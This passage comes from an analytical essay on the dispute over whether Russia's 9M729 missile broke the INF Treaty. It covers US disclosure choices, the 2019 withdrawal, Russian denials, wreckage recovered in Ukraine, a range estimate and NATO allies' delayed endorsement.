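He had a point, though an innocent government might also hesitate to tell a rival about a secret missile. The test also had drawbacks. A few meetings could have shown whether Russia would admit to the missile, but the Americans withheld its name for more than four years. Kristensen complained that their silence allowed Russia to "play dumb". Pomper and a co-author argued that without clear public evidence, the strongest American reprisals could have given Russia an excuse to leave a treaty it already found inconvenient.

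Officials may also have been reluctant to publish the two-launcher explanation because it would have led people to ask why the United States had watched the tests for three years before recognising a violation. It would also have made a serious charge sound like a dispute about whether a launcher was mobile. No official has given either reason.

Podvig was mostly right. The Obama administration could have published two or three sentences about the fixed and mobile launchers in 2014 while keeping the designators, dates and telemetry secret. This might not have changed Russia's behaviour, since Moscow already had a fuller version and still denied everything. It would have most helped allied publics, members of parliament and independent analysts, who spent four years arguing about the wrong missiles.

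### Leaving the treaty

Until October 2018 both administrations said they wanted to save the treaty. In 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the violation increased the risk to allies, but that the United States had "an ample supply" of cruise missiles for ships and aircraft. In early 2017 Jim Mattis, Trump's nominee for defence secretary, said the Russian missile would not bring a significant military advantage.

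That December the Trump administration began research on its own ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed such research but banned producing or testing the missile. Thompson (2018), the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Senate the following September that this work was a direct counter to Russia, and that the United States would stop developing the missile if Russia complied with the treaty.

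On 20 October Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. He cited Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty, and said that the United States would have to develop such missiles too. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The suspension legally depended on the finding against Russia, but the withdrawal did not require a violation.

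In its announcement, the White House (2019) focused mainly on Russia, stating that only the verifiable destruction of the Russian missiles and their launchers could save the treaty. It added that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the ranges the treaty covered. These claims are hard to reconcile. Russian compliance would have been enough if Russia's violation was the whole problem, but if the United States needed new missiles because of China, it would still have needed them after Russia had destroyed every 9M729.

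China was probably a real motive for at least some officials. Trump cited China from the start, and within three days of the treaty's end Defense Secretary Mark Esper was talking about possible American missiles in Asia. South Korea's defence ministry responded that it had not discussed hosting any, according to statements collected by the Arms Control Association (2019). But McKeon's testimony weakens the military argument. Missiles on ships and aircraft could already reach Chinese targets, and the Pentagon had considered them sufficient three years earlier.

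The Diplomat attributed the withdrawal largely to John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, who it said had never seen an arms control agreement he liked. This fits Bolton's reputation but doesn't establish how much he influenced Trump's decision. One critic in the Arms Control Association's collection said the administration had "played into Putin's hands" by abandoning serious diplomacy. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, replied that he did not regard the decision as an American withdrawal, because Russia had never kept to the treaty.

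The Trump administration's motives for leaving the treaty are a poor guide to whether the charge was true, because the Obama administration had already made the finding in 2014, when it wanted to keep the treaty and had good political reasons to hope Russia was complying.

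## How did Russia answer, and what has later evidence shown?

Russia denied breaking the INF Treaty from the first American complaint in 2013 until after the treaty ended. Its reasons changed, mostly when the Americans disclosed something new. By late 2018 it was saying that the 9M729 existed but could fly only 480 km. In 2025 Russia began firing the missile at Ukraine repeatedly, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

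### From "case closed" to 480 km

According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia replied in 2013 that it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. That is hard to reconcile with its later complaint that it did not know which missile the United States meant. An innocent government could have checked all its cruise missile programmes and found nothing wrong, but it would then have had less need to be told which missile was in question.

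In June 2015 the Russian foreign ministry called the charge "completely false", as Reif reported. Any accused government would say that, so the denial isn't evidence either way. In February 2017 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said nobody had formally notified Russia of any compliance problem (Bodner, 2017, *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation*). He was wrong, though he may have been badly briefed. President Obama had written to President Putin about the finding in July 2014, and the two governments had discussed it in the Special Verification Commission three months before Peskov spoke.

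After the United States named the 9M729 in November 2017, Russia stopped asking which missile it was and began to defend the missile. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, gave the fullest defence at a briefing on 26 November 2018. He said that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system, and that it had flown less than 480 km when Russia fired it to its maximum range in September 2017. The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) described the briefing as apparently Moscow's first public acknowledgement of the missile.

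In August 2019 he added that Russia had "never denied" the missile's existence, according to Interfax's *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range*. That may be literally true, since Russia could not deny a missile by name before hearing the name. But Russia could probably have identified the missile earlier from the details Washington says it supplied.

The figure of 480 km was not enough to rebut the charge by itself, because under the treaty's definition of range a short flight was evidence of compliance only if the tank had been full. Ryabkov therefore said that Russia had also given the Americans technical information showing that the design left no room for extra fuel. If true, this would have cleared Russia, and an innocent government would certainly have said it. But Russia could easily have supported the claim with drawings or an opened missile,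 and it made neither public in 2018.

### Who was fishing for secrets?

According to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Ryabkov said that a proper investigation needed three things from Washington: the name of the missile, the particular launches alleged to have broken the treaty, and the data behind the claim about range. In a December interview with the newspaper Kommersant, translated in MEMRI's *Deputy FM Ryabkov* (2018), he said that Washington had taken years to provide the name, had provided the test dates five days before President Trump announced the withdrawal, and had never provided the data.

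Esin (2019), a retired Russian general, supports part of this in *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal*. He writes that the American embassy delivered a detailed list of questions a few days before the announcement. Ryabkov said that Russia had almost finished its reply when Trump spoke. According to Defense Daily, Andrea Thompson of the State Department told reporters that the United States had repeatedly shown Russia its intelligence, including the dates of the tests. Both accounts can be true if the United States gave Russia the dates late.

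The request for a name and dates was fair, because Russian officials could have used them to search their own records. The request for data was more doubtful. Russia had its own telemetry from every flight, so once it knew the date and the launch pad, it could have said what it had fired that day and how far it had gone. Ryabkov called the data the most important of the three, but an innocent Russia would have needed it less than the other two. The data would have been the most useful of the three to Russian counterintelligence, because tracking data or intercepted telemetry would have shown what American sensors could pick up.

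He did have one good argument for it, since a government that believes its accuser has made a mistake needs to see the calculation to find it. He complained that the Americans had refused to analyse the data jointly. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s had depended on an error of that kind in the accuser's calculation.

Russia made the same accusation against the United States. Ryabkov said the Americans had asked for the dates and places of every 9M729 test, and for a list of the other missile systems Russia had tested at the same site over a longer period. He thought they wanted to pick out "dubious" launches afterwards and to "scan" Russian missile research. That may have been their aim, but they also had a legitimate reason to ask, because they could check whether Russia's list left out any launch that American sensors had seen. This check only works if the accused does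 not know what the accuser has seen, so the Americans had a reason to withhold their own dates until Russia had answered.

Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. Ryabkov said instead that Russia had corrected the Americans' mistaken ideas about the launchers. He did not say publicly which missile, if not the 9M729, had made those flights.

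### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the INF Treaty in three ways. Thomas Moore, a former Senate committee staff member, replied in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that an American violation would not be a defence to the charge about Russia's missile. He was right, but two of the three complaints still deserved an answer.

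Russia's weakest counter-accusation concerned the rockets that the United States fired as targets in missile defence tests. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 km. The Pentagon's Brian McKeon answered that the treaty expressly allowed old booster stages for research and development. It banned missiles that a country had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and these targets had never carried a warhead.

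Armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper were a harder case. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and a Reaper fits that definition fairly well. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone with a remote pilot may not be unmanned, but that reading is strained. McKeon argued more convincingly that drones, unlike missiles, return and fly again. The negotiators of 1987 were plainly not thinking of reusable aircraft. According to The War Zone, Ryabkov did not really dispute that drones differ from cruise missiles, but complained that Washington would not agree to a formal clarification, which is the kind of issue the commission existed to resolve.

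The complaint about the Mk 41 launcher had substance. American warships use it to fire several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range far above 500 km. The United States had installed a version on land in Romania for Aegis Ashore, its missile defence system in Europe, and was building another site in Poland. Ryabkov called this "perhaps, our greatest alarm", TASS reported.

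McKeon conceded that the system on land looked much like the one on a cruiser. According to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, he said that it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment for a Tomahawk, and that nobody had tested it with one. The treaty's wording also supported the American case, since it banned launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles and the Tomahawk was then a naval weapon.

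The American legal case was good, but Russia could not check the facts behind it, because satellites cannot show what software a launcher lacks. Earlier treaties had sometimes required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not require them for these launchers. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on an island off California, and it flew more than 500 km. The test showed that a Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk with the right equipment, which is what had worried the Russians, but it did not show that the launchers in Romania could do so.

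Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia's concern about the US launchers was legitimate but did not consider them a violation. In VOA's *Putin Makes Suspect Claim on Missile Deployment*, he said the two problems were not equivalent but saw "obvious trade space" between them. Russia could change or scrap the 9M729, and the United States could accept measures to show that its launchers were purely defensive.

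### Two commission meetings and two hours in Geneva

In November 2016 the United States convened the Special Verification Commission for the first time since 2000. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended, as successors to the Soviet Union. The Americans would not publicly name the missile and the Russians would not admit to it, so the delegations had little to examine together. By the next meeting, in December 2017, the delegations had a name for the missile. Russia then denied that the missile had flown a banned distance or that telemetry from its tests supported the charge.

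To get further, either the Americans would have had to show how they knew that the missile on the truck was the same type as the one from the test stand, or the Russians would have had to produce their flight records. The commission could not compel either side to do so. Esin adds that the commission's format did not provide for regular exchanges between technical experts, although Ryabkov said that some expert consultations did take place.

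Ryabkov and Thompson met in Geneva for about two hours on 15 January 2019. Russia offered to show American experts the missile and its launcher if the Americans would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Russia had changed its position. A month earlier, Ryabkov had told Kommersant that a display was not justified and would set a bad precedent ("give them an inch and they'll take a mile", in MEMRI's translation). He had also said that the Americans never asked for one.

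Thompson turned down the offer. She said that looking at the missile could not confirm how far it flew, and that Russia had to destroy it, along with its launchers and equipment, in a way the United States could verify. She later compared inspecting a static display to judging how far a car can go by looking at it. Space War reported that the Americans wanted to see the missile being tested.

Her objection to the display was sound, but a test flight has a similar weakness. If Russia chose the missile and filled the tank, a flight of 480 km would show only that the missile could fly at least that far. To find the maximum range, inspectors would have had to pick a missile from an army unit and watch it fly until the fuel ran out. They could also have opened the missile and measured its tank, which would have been cheaper.

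The United States could have answered the Russian offer by asking for one of these. Esin says that it refused even to consider the offer's merits. An exchange would have treated the Romanian launchers as a problem as serious as the 9M729, an equivalence Washington rejected, and Trump had announced the withdrawal three months earlier. The Americans very likely no longer expected to stay in the treaty. But they would have lost little by asking to measure a fuel tank, and a Russian refusal would have been informative.

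### The canister at Patriot Park

Russia held its display anyway, on 23 January, at an exhibition centre in Patriot Park outside Moscow. It invited foreign military attachés, and about 250 journalists came. The United States, Britain, France and Germany stayed away. The Congressional Research Service says no NATO country sent an official, while SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says most of the allies refused.

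Sources also differ on what the visitors saw. Esin describes a missile on a stand. The defence ministry said that visitors saw the missile for the first time, in an account that Polygon Journal reposted as *Russian Defence Ministry briefs military attaches with presentation of 9M729 missile*. But the account lists only a launcher and two canisters, one for the 9M729 and one for the older 9M728. SIPRI could not establish whether the canister or the launcher held a 9M729.

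Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile troops and artillery, said the 9M729 had a more powerful warhead and better guidance than the earlier missile, which made its canister 53 cm longer. He said the engines, fuel system and amount of fuel were the same, and that the extra weight had cut the range by 10 km, to 480 km. Troops could not add fuel, he said, because Russia fuelled both missiles at the factory and delivered them in their canisters.

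Visitors could have measured the canister to find the missile's maximum possible length, but everything that determined its range was inside. The size of the fuel tank and the engine's fuel consumption would have set a fairly firm upper limit on that range, but visitors could not verify the tank's size from a diagram. Even if Russia had opened the missile, it might have been a model built for the occasion. Esin's view that the briefing was enough to satisfy any unbiased military expert is therefore much too generous.

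Matveyevsky also discussed Kapustin Yar, where the Americans said the illegal tests had taken place. He said Russia had launched more than 100 missiles there between 2008 and 2014, and that every surface-to-surface missile had stayed within the treaty's limit except strategic ones, which the treaty did not cover. He had therefore attributed the longer flights to strategic missiles, though VOA read reports of the briefing as an admission of illegal flights.

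Matveyevsky's statement contradicted Coats, who had described flights "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher. His list of the armed forces branches that used the Kapustin Yar range also omitted the navy. Russia's naval Kalibr missile flew more than 1,500 km in attacks on Syria in 2015, so Russia must have tested it at long range somewhere. If it did so there, Matveyevsky had left out the flights most like those in the American accusation.

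Another possible gap is the meaning of "range". The treaty measured a cruise missile's range along its whole flight path. A missile that flies in loops can cover 1,000 km and land 200 km from its launcher, and a general who measured in a straight line could truthfully call that a short flight. Nobody has shown that Matveyevsky did this. But the possibility of looping flights weakens an argument by Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center, who told Bodner that Russia could not secretly test intermediate-range missiles from Kapustin Yar because it would need the cooperation of a Central Asian state. His argument applies better to ballistic missiles, which cannot fly in loops.

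The American embassy said the display had not changed anybody's conclusion. A last round of talks in Beijing failed at the end of January, and the United States suspended its obligations two days later. On 7 February, according to RFE/RL, Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launch system in Romania. This demand closely matched the American one about the 9M729.

### Wreckage near Lviv

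On 5 October 2025 a Russian missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine, and killed five civilians. Two of the fragments were marked 9M729. At the end of that month, Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, as saying that Russia had been attacking with this missile. His statement was the first confirmation that it had been used in combat. Another senior official said Russia had launched it 23 times since 21 August, and twice in 2022. A military source said the missile of 5 October had flown over 1,200 km, and Ukraine's prosecutor general's office repeated the figure in writing in November.

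All of this came from a government that was at war with Russia and was asking Washington for Tomahawks at the time. The physical evidence is better. Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College, who had written about the 9M729 since 2015, examined the first photographs with other analysts and found that the engine, its panelling and a tube full of cabling matched what he expected.

In February 2026 Reuters obtained ten more images of debris from Ukrainian law enforcement sources, according to its report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Lewis said the debris appeared to be from the 9M729 and resembled related missiles. Analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that the debris came from a 9M729. The fragments were reportedly found in four regions of western Ukraine, though Reuters could not verify where or when the images were taken. One source said Russia had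 fired at least four more of the missiles on 17 February, and others since October.

The village's location provides a rough check on the Ukrainian figure. Reuters put Lapaiivka more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile fired from Russian soil would have exceeded the old limit even if the Ukrainians misjudged the launch point. This would not hold for a launch from Belarus, which is much closer, but neither Reuters report mentions one.

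Ryabkov had refused to display the missile in 2018, partly because doing so might disclose sensitive information to an adversary. Lewis was surprised that Russia would now let experts study the missile's fragments and its performance in combat. He suggested that Russia might be running short of other advanced cruise missiles.

### How far should a missile of this size fly?

The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimated the range from Russia's own measurements, in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*. His method is simple:

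range = speed × mass of fuel ÷ fuel burned per hour

He assumed the missile was 6.73 metres long and 51.3 cm across, which matched the size Russia had stated. After allowing for the wings, air inlet and structure, he estimated that it had room for 433 litres of fuel. A dense missile fuel weighs 0.94 kg per litre, so the missile could carry 407 kg of it.

According to open sources, the engine produces at most about 449 kg of thrust and burns 0.7 kg of fuel an hour per kilogram of thrust, or 314 kg an hour at full power. Hoffmann assumed that cruising at 800 km/h takes 60 per cent of full thrust, which burns 188 kg an hour. At that rate, the missile's fuel would last 2.16 hours and it would fly 1,728 km.

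Several of these inputs are guesses, so the table below shows how much they matter. The speed is 800 km/h throughout.

| Assumption | Fuel | Burned per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's inputs | 407 kg | 188 kg | 1,728 km |
| Ordinary kerosene, at 0.8 kg per litre | 346 kg | 188 kg | about 1,470 km |
| 80 per cent thrust | 407 kg | 251 kg | about 1,300 km |
| Full thrust all the way | 407 kg | 314 kg | about 1,040 km |
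| Half the fuel volume | 204 kg | 188 kg | about 860 km |
| Half the volume, kerosene and 80 per cent thrust | 173 kg | 251 kg | about 550 km |

Even the last row, which combines three unfavourable assumptions, gives a range above 500 km. With Hoffmann's engine settings, Russia's figure of 480 km would mean that the missile carries only about 120 litres of fuel, a little over a quarter of what he found room for. A flight of 1,200 km would need about 300 litres, which would fit easily. Other outside estimates are higher. Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution once put the range at 2,000 km, though DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* quotes him as calling that "just an estimate", and a website of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gives 2,500 km.

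The calculation also implies a long range for the older 9M728, which the United States never accused of breaking the treaty. Even if the newer missile's extra 53 cm held only fuel, about 110 litres, the same method gives the older missile a range of nearly 1,300 km without that fuel. Hoffmann accepts this and thinks that the 9M728 may have been illegal too. Alternatively, the older missile may have had a small tank for its size, in which case outside dimensions are a poor guide to the range of this family of missiles. Hoffmann's estimate makes the Russian figure hard to believe, but it cannot explain why Washington objected only to the newer missile.

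### From 2025 back to 2014

If the Ukrainian account is right, the 9M729 that Russia fired in October 2025 could fly more than twice as far as the INF Treaty allowed. The treaty had ended in August 2019, so the launch did not violate it. The launch is evidence of an earlier violation only if the missile was essentially the same while the treaty was in force.

Russia could legally have given it a bigger tank after that date. But at the same speed and fuel consumption, going from 480 km to 1,200 km takes two and a half times as much fuel, and designers would have had to shrink something else or lengthen the body to fit it. Russia would also have had to keep the old name after the redesign. By its own account, it had given the 9M728 a new designation after changing the warhead and guidance and adding half a metre. A redesign that more than doubled the range would probably have led to a new designation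 too.

The flights over Ukraine do not confirm the American account of the tests before 2015, because wreckage near Lviv cannot show whether the same missile flew from both a fixed stand and a truck at Kapustin Yar. This gap matters less because the treaty limited a missile's capability. If the 2014 missile had the same fuel tank as the 2025 missile, the finding was correct even if American intelligence had misread some of the tests.

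The American charge was therefore very probably true. But the evidence is weaker than for the Krasnoyarsk radar, where an internal Soviet note and a foreign minister's speech confirmed the violation. A fragment marked with a manufacture date before August 2019, from a missile that had flown well over 500 km, would come close to proving the charge. The Jerusalem Post mentions a serial number, 0274, on one piece, but no date.

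Reuters asked the Russian defence ministry for comment in October 2025 and February 2026, and reported no reply either time. The ministry could have said that it extended the missile's range after the treaty ended. Such an extension would have been legal, and it would have reconciled the flight with the 480 km range the ministry claimed in 2019.

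## Why did it take NATO allies years to endorse the finding?

American officials told NATO governments in January 2014 of the charge that Russia's 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty. The allies had to judge that charge years before any wreckage of the missile landed in western Ukraine. Their foreign ministers endorsed it on 4 December 2018, six weeks after President Trump said he would leave the treaty. By then the endorsement could still affect who was blamed for the treaty's end, but it was very late to save the treaty.

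### From "concerns" to "material breach"

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, acts by consensus, so its statements can go no further than the most reluctant member will accept, which is why small changes in their wording matter.

At their summits in Wales in 2014 and Warsaw in 2016, NATO leaders called on Russia to comply fully and verifiably with the INF Treaty. They hinted at a problem without accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. The German federal government's *Vorwürfe der Nichteinhaltung des INF-Vertrags für nukleare Mittelstreckensysteme* (2018), an answer to opposition members of parliament, mentions both appeals.

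In a February 2017 answer to parliament, the German government said that it was concerned about the American assessment that Russia was violating the treaty, and that it took the charge seriously (Bundesregierung, *Aktueller Stand des Washingtoner Vertragswerks über nukleare Mittelstreckensysteme (INF-Verträge)*, 2017). On a strict reading, the government did not endorse the assessment.

That December, NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* (2017) went further, saying that allies had "identified a Russian missile system that raises serious concerns". RFE/RL called this the alliance's most forceful statement to date, but the statement still treated a Russian violation as hypothetical. When German members of parliament asked which allies had identified the missile, their government replied that the Council decides by consensus, without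 naming any.

*The INF Treaty* (Kubiak, 2018) reports that during 2018 NATO added that it would assume Russia was in violation unless Moscow gave a credible response. The allies were now drawing a conclusion from Russia's failure to explain itself, which they could do without revealing any intelligence.

In a statement on 4 December 2018, NATO foreign ministers finally accused Russia outright, saying that the allies had themselves "concluded" that Russia had developed and fielded the 9M729 and that the missile violated the treaty. On the legal question they deferred to Washington, saying that they "strongly support the finding of the United States" that Russia was in material breach. This wording was sensible because only a party to the treaty could invoke a material breach. The ministers published their text before Secretary of State Pompeo made his own announcement that day, according to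 *USA kündigen (unter Vorbehalt) INF-Vertrag* (2018), a post on the German defence blog Augen geradeaus!.

### Competing explanations for the delay

Anna Péczeli, a Hungarian nuclear policy researcher, wrote in a commentary for the European Leadership Network that allies were sceptical because the United States had shared little evidence. In December 2015, researchers from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies visited NATO's front-line states, which had more reason than most to ask about a new Russian missile. They found that officials there knew very little about the issue, although members of Congress had by then heard about it dozens of times.

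Chancellor Angela Merkel's parliamentary group gave a different account. According to the CDU/CSU's *FAQ INF Vertrag* (2019), Washington had raised its suspicion in NATO early and backed it up credibly. The group was defending the alliance's position by then, and it did not say when the convincing evidence arrived. Both accounts could be true if the Americans briefed only a few people in Brussels and the larger capitals, and the information went no further.

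Some governments also initially found the evidence "not compelling enough", according to Kubiak, who cites a press briefing by the American ambassador to NATO. The ambassador had no obvious reason to exaggerate allied doubts. In November 2017 the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, showed allied ministers evidence that Russian units had the missile. Some still doubted that this proved a violation, according to a Der Spiegel report summarised in Israel Defense's *Russia Violated INF Treaty, Deployed Nuclear-Capable Missiles*. Their doubt was reasonable if that was all they saw, because a missile's presence at a base does not show its range.

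The allies' legal position is a weaker explanation. In 2017 the German government pointed out that it was not a party to the treaty, had not taken part in the Special Verification Commission and could not report what had happened there. This was still true in December 2018, when Germany joined the accusation. Being outside the treaty made it easier to stay quiet, but some other change must have led Germany to join.

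Fear of a new missile debate probably mattered more, at least in Germany. In 1979 NATO had responded to new Soviet missiles by threatening to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. *Russia, NATO, and the INF Treaty* (Kühn and Péczeli, 2017) describes how risky many European governments thought this was. The deployments brought mass protests, and a European government that said Russia had broken the INF Treaty could expect voters to ask whether American missiles were coming back. In a working paper, the German government's security academy (BAKS, 2017) observed that many allies disliked discussing the problem in public.

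*Russia, Germany, and the INF*, a commentary published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes the strongest version of this argument. It says Berlin stayed silent even after German, French, Dutch and other intelligence services had verified the American charge, because a parliamentary election was approaching and Berlin considered a missile debate toxic. If this means the September 2017 election, as it seems to, Germany was still expressing only "concern" in March 2018 about something its own services had already confirmed. But the commentary gives no source for the verification, and it was written to persuade Germany to take rearmament seriously.

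Kubiak thinks disagreement over how to handle Russia was probably the most important cause of the delay. Some allies wanted to keep talking to Moscow, while others thought it respected only strength. The new missile also gave the allies little reason to decide quickly, since Russia could already hit European targets with other weapons.

The allies were already silent before 2017, while Barack Obama was president, so distrust of Trump cannot explain that period. After that, the distrust mostly concerned how Washington would respond to the violation. Three weeks before Trump announced the withdrawal, Mattis had promised the allies that the United States would decide "in concert" with them. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called the announcement a mistake, while the British defence secretary said he stood "absolutely resolute" with Trump. Mistrust of Trump also gave some governments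 a reason to go along with him. Kubiak told the German broadcaster DW that they had other business with Trump and did not want to anger him (*European allies muted on nuclear treaty's demise*, 2018).

The United States presented evidence and applied pressure at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changed the allies' minds. At the November 2017 meeting, Mattis also warned that the United States would act alone if NATO had no common position by the following summer, and the Council used stronger language a month later. Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, shortly before a round of intelligence briefings and the December endorsement.

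The allies' delay is therefore poor evidence that the American intelligence was weak. Limited intelligence sharing probably explains much of the delay up to 2017, but a government that feared a debate over missiles would have been slow to endorse even perfect evidence. The allies' sudden agreement in December 2018 is also not very good evidence that the intelligence was strong.

### The Dutch letter

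On 27 November 2018 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Stef Blok and Ank Bijleveld, sent a letter to their parliament. *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018) says that the Netherlands "kan eigenstandig bevestigen" (can independently confirm) that Russia had developed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range of more than 500 km, and was now bringing it into service. If true, this was enough to establish a violation, and it contradicted Russia on the most important point, the missile's range.

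The ministers did not say which service had obtained the intelligence, or how or when. They gave no test dates and described the range only as "more than 500 km". They also did not mention the fixed and mobile launchers, which were central to the American reasoning and which Coats described publicly three days later. The Dutch may have reached their conclusion by different reasoning, or they may have followed the American reasoning without disclosing it.

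The word "eigenstandig" is ambiguous. It most naturally means here that the Netherlands had its own evidence, which would make the letter a claim of independent corroboration. But a minister could stretch the word to cover Dutch analysts drawing their own conclusions from American data. RFE/RL was also cautious, and its report, reposted on Johnson's Russia List as *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*, described the letter as the first public corroboration by a NATO ally "if true".

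The Dutch government had some reason not to exaggerate. It wanted to save the treaty, and a parliamentary motion had asked it to try, but confirming the violation made that harder. However, the letter also called on the allies to condemn Russia, which they did a week later. Confirmation from a second country was useful to Washington at that moment, whatever its basis.

### What Germany saw

On 20 November, a week before the Dutch ministers spoke, Merkel said "we know" that Russia has not been keeping to the treaty for some time, but she did not say how she knew. *Regionale Instabilität nach dem Ende des INF-Vertrags*, Kühn's 2019 statement to a parliamentary subcommittee, quotes her remark.

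Germany's intelligence services reportedly judged the American evidence convincing at the end of that month. RFE/RL, citing Der Spiegel, reported that American officials had shared raw intelligence, including satellite images of one of the missile's flights and material on the companies that made the missile and its launchers. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reported that Coats was also due to brief allied defence and intelligence officials in Brussels.

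In 2019 the German government said that its knowledge came from a long process of examining the available facts carefully and critically, in close exchange with the United States and other allies. The Bundesregierung's *Der INF-Vertrag, die Stationierung von US-Mittelstreckenraketen in Deutschland* (2024) reproduces a question in which opposition members quoted this statement. The statement is consistent with Germany having studied evidence gathered by others. It doesn't claim that Germany had evidence of its own, though it doesn't rule that out.

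In March 2018, members of parliament asked whether the government had findings of its own. The government declined to answer in full, even in classified form, because the details could harm cooperation with foreign intelligence services. In 2024 it added that passing on another state's intelligence without permission could break a secrecy agreement with that state.

German legislators were therefore in a worse position than members of Congress to judge the evidence. A government generally cannot show its parliament intelligence from an ally unless that ally agrees, so the parliament has to trust its government, which is itself relying on what another government collected.

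### Three grounds for agreeing

A government can endorse an accusation because it trusts the accuser, has seen the accuser's evidence, or has evidence of its own. The German and Dutch cases help to separate these three grounds.

Germany took Washington's word about the American launchers in Romania. When members of parliament asked in 2024 whether the government had checked Washington's statement that the launchers lacked the software to fire cruise missiles, it answered that it had no reason to doubt the American account. For Russia's 9M729 missile, the German government appears to have looked at the evidence itself.

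| Ground | Example | How the endorsement could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the accuser | Germany on the launchers in Romania | The accuser is mistaken or lying |
| Sight of the accuser's evidence | Germany on the 9M729 | The accuser left out contrary evidence, or its sensors or sources misled both governments |
| Evidence of one's own | The Netherlands on the 9M729, if the letter means what it seems to | Both governments made separate errors, or relied on the same bad source without knowing it |

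The NATO statement of December 2018 does not distinguish between these grounds. Some of the 29 member governments may not have examined the evidence, let alone collected any. A second working paper from the German security academy (BAKS 2018) says that all NATO partners now supported the American charge, although final certainty was lacking. Some of the smaller members probably relied mostly on trust in Washington and the larger European intelligence services.

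Trust between allies had proved misplaced before. In the yellow rain case, an outsider who counted Britain as independent confirmation would have been badly misled. The Dutch letter is stronger evidence because it at least claims a separate basis for its conclusion.

### Agreement about blame

In the December statement, the allies agreed on who was responsible. When the United States suspended its obligations on 1 February 2019, they said in NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* (2019) that they "fully support this action". Germany joined that consensus, although its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had called the withdrawal announcement a mistake the previous October. Maas had also accepted much of the American position on proof. "Just looking at one missile won't be enough", he said in January, according to Shephard Media's *German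 FM says up to Russia to save missile treaty*.

This unity helped Washington. Kühn and Péczeli had warned in 2017 that an American withdrawal would let Moscow put the blame on the United States. At least officially, NATO governments blamed Russia instead. On the day the treaty ended, they declared in NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) that Russia bore "sole responsibility".

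It was too strong to call Russia solely responsible. Russia very probably caused the dispute by building the missile, but the United States decided to leave the treaty. Péczeli held Russia mainly responsible, but also criticised the Europeans for reacting late and Washington for leaving before it had tried every other option.

The allies' agreement also did less to persuade the public. Kühn told the Bundestag subcommittee in May 2019 that nobody had shown the world evidence of the violation, and that the Kremlin was skilfully using this to present itself as the victim. He urged Germany to press for the release of more American intelligence. Five years later, members of the BSW, a small German opposition party, still wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had presented any proof. The government replied flatly that Russia had broken the treaty.

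Russia kept the missile and denied the violation, and the treaty ended on schedule. In August 2025, Russia dropped what it called its voluntary observance of the treaty's limits, citing planned American deployments in Germany and elsewhere (Augen geradeaus!, *Zur Dokumentation*, 2025).

### Would earlier sharing have helped?

Péczeli thinks the Europeans missed an important opportunity to save the treaty. She says that for four years they did little more than put a paragraph in NATO communiqués, and that none of them raised the matter with Russia in bilateral meetings. That last claim may go too far, since the German and Dutch governments told their parliaments otherwise. Germany said in 2017 that it regularly urged both parties to settle the dispute, and the Dutch letter mentions bilateral contacts. But neither government had endorsed the charge, so their appeals probably didn't worry Moscow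 much.

Better-informed allies could have put more pressure on Russia, and sooner. According to the United States, Russia began deploying the missile only in 2017, and a government can probably cancel a test programme more easily than it can take missiles away from its army. The Europeans also had economic leverage. Germany was Russia's second-largest trading partner, and two weeks before the treaty ended, *Europe and the INF Crisis* (Kühn, 2019) suggested imposing new sanctions and calling the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline into question.

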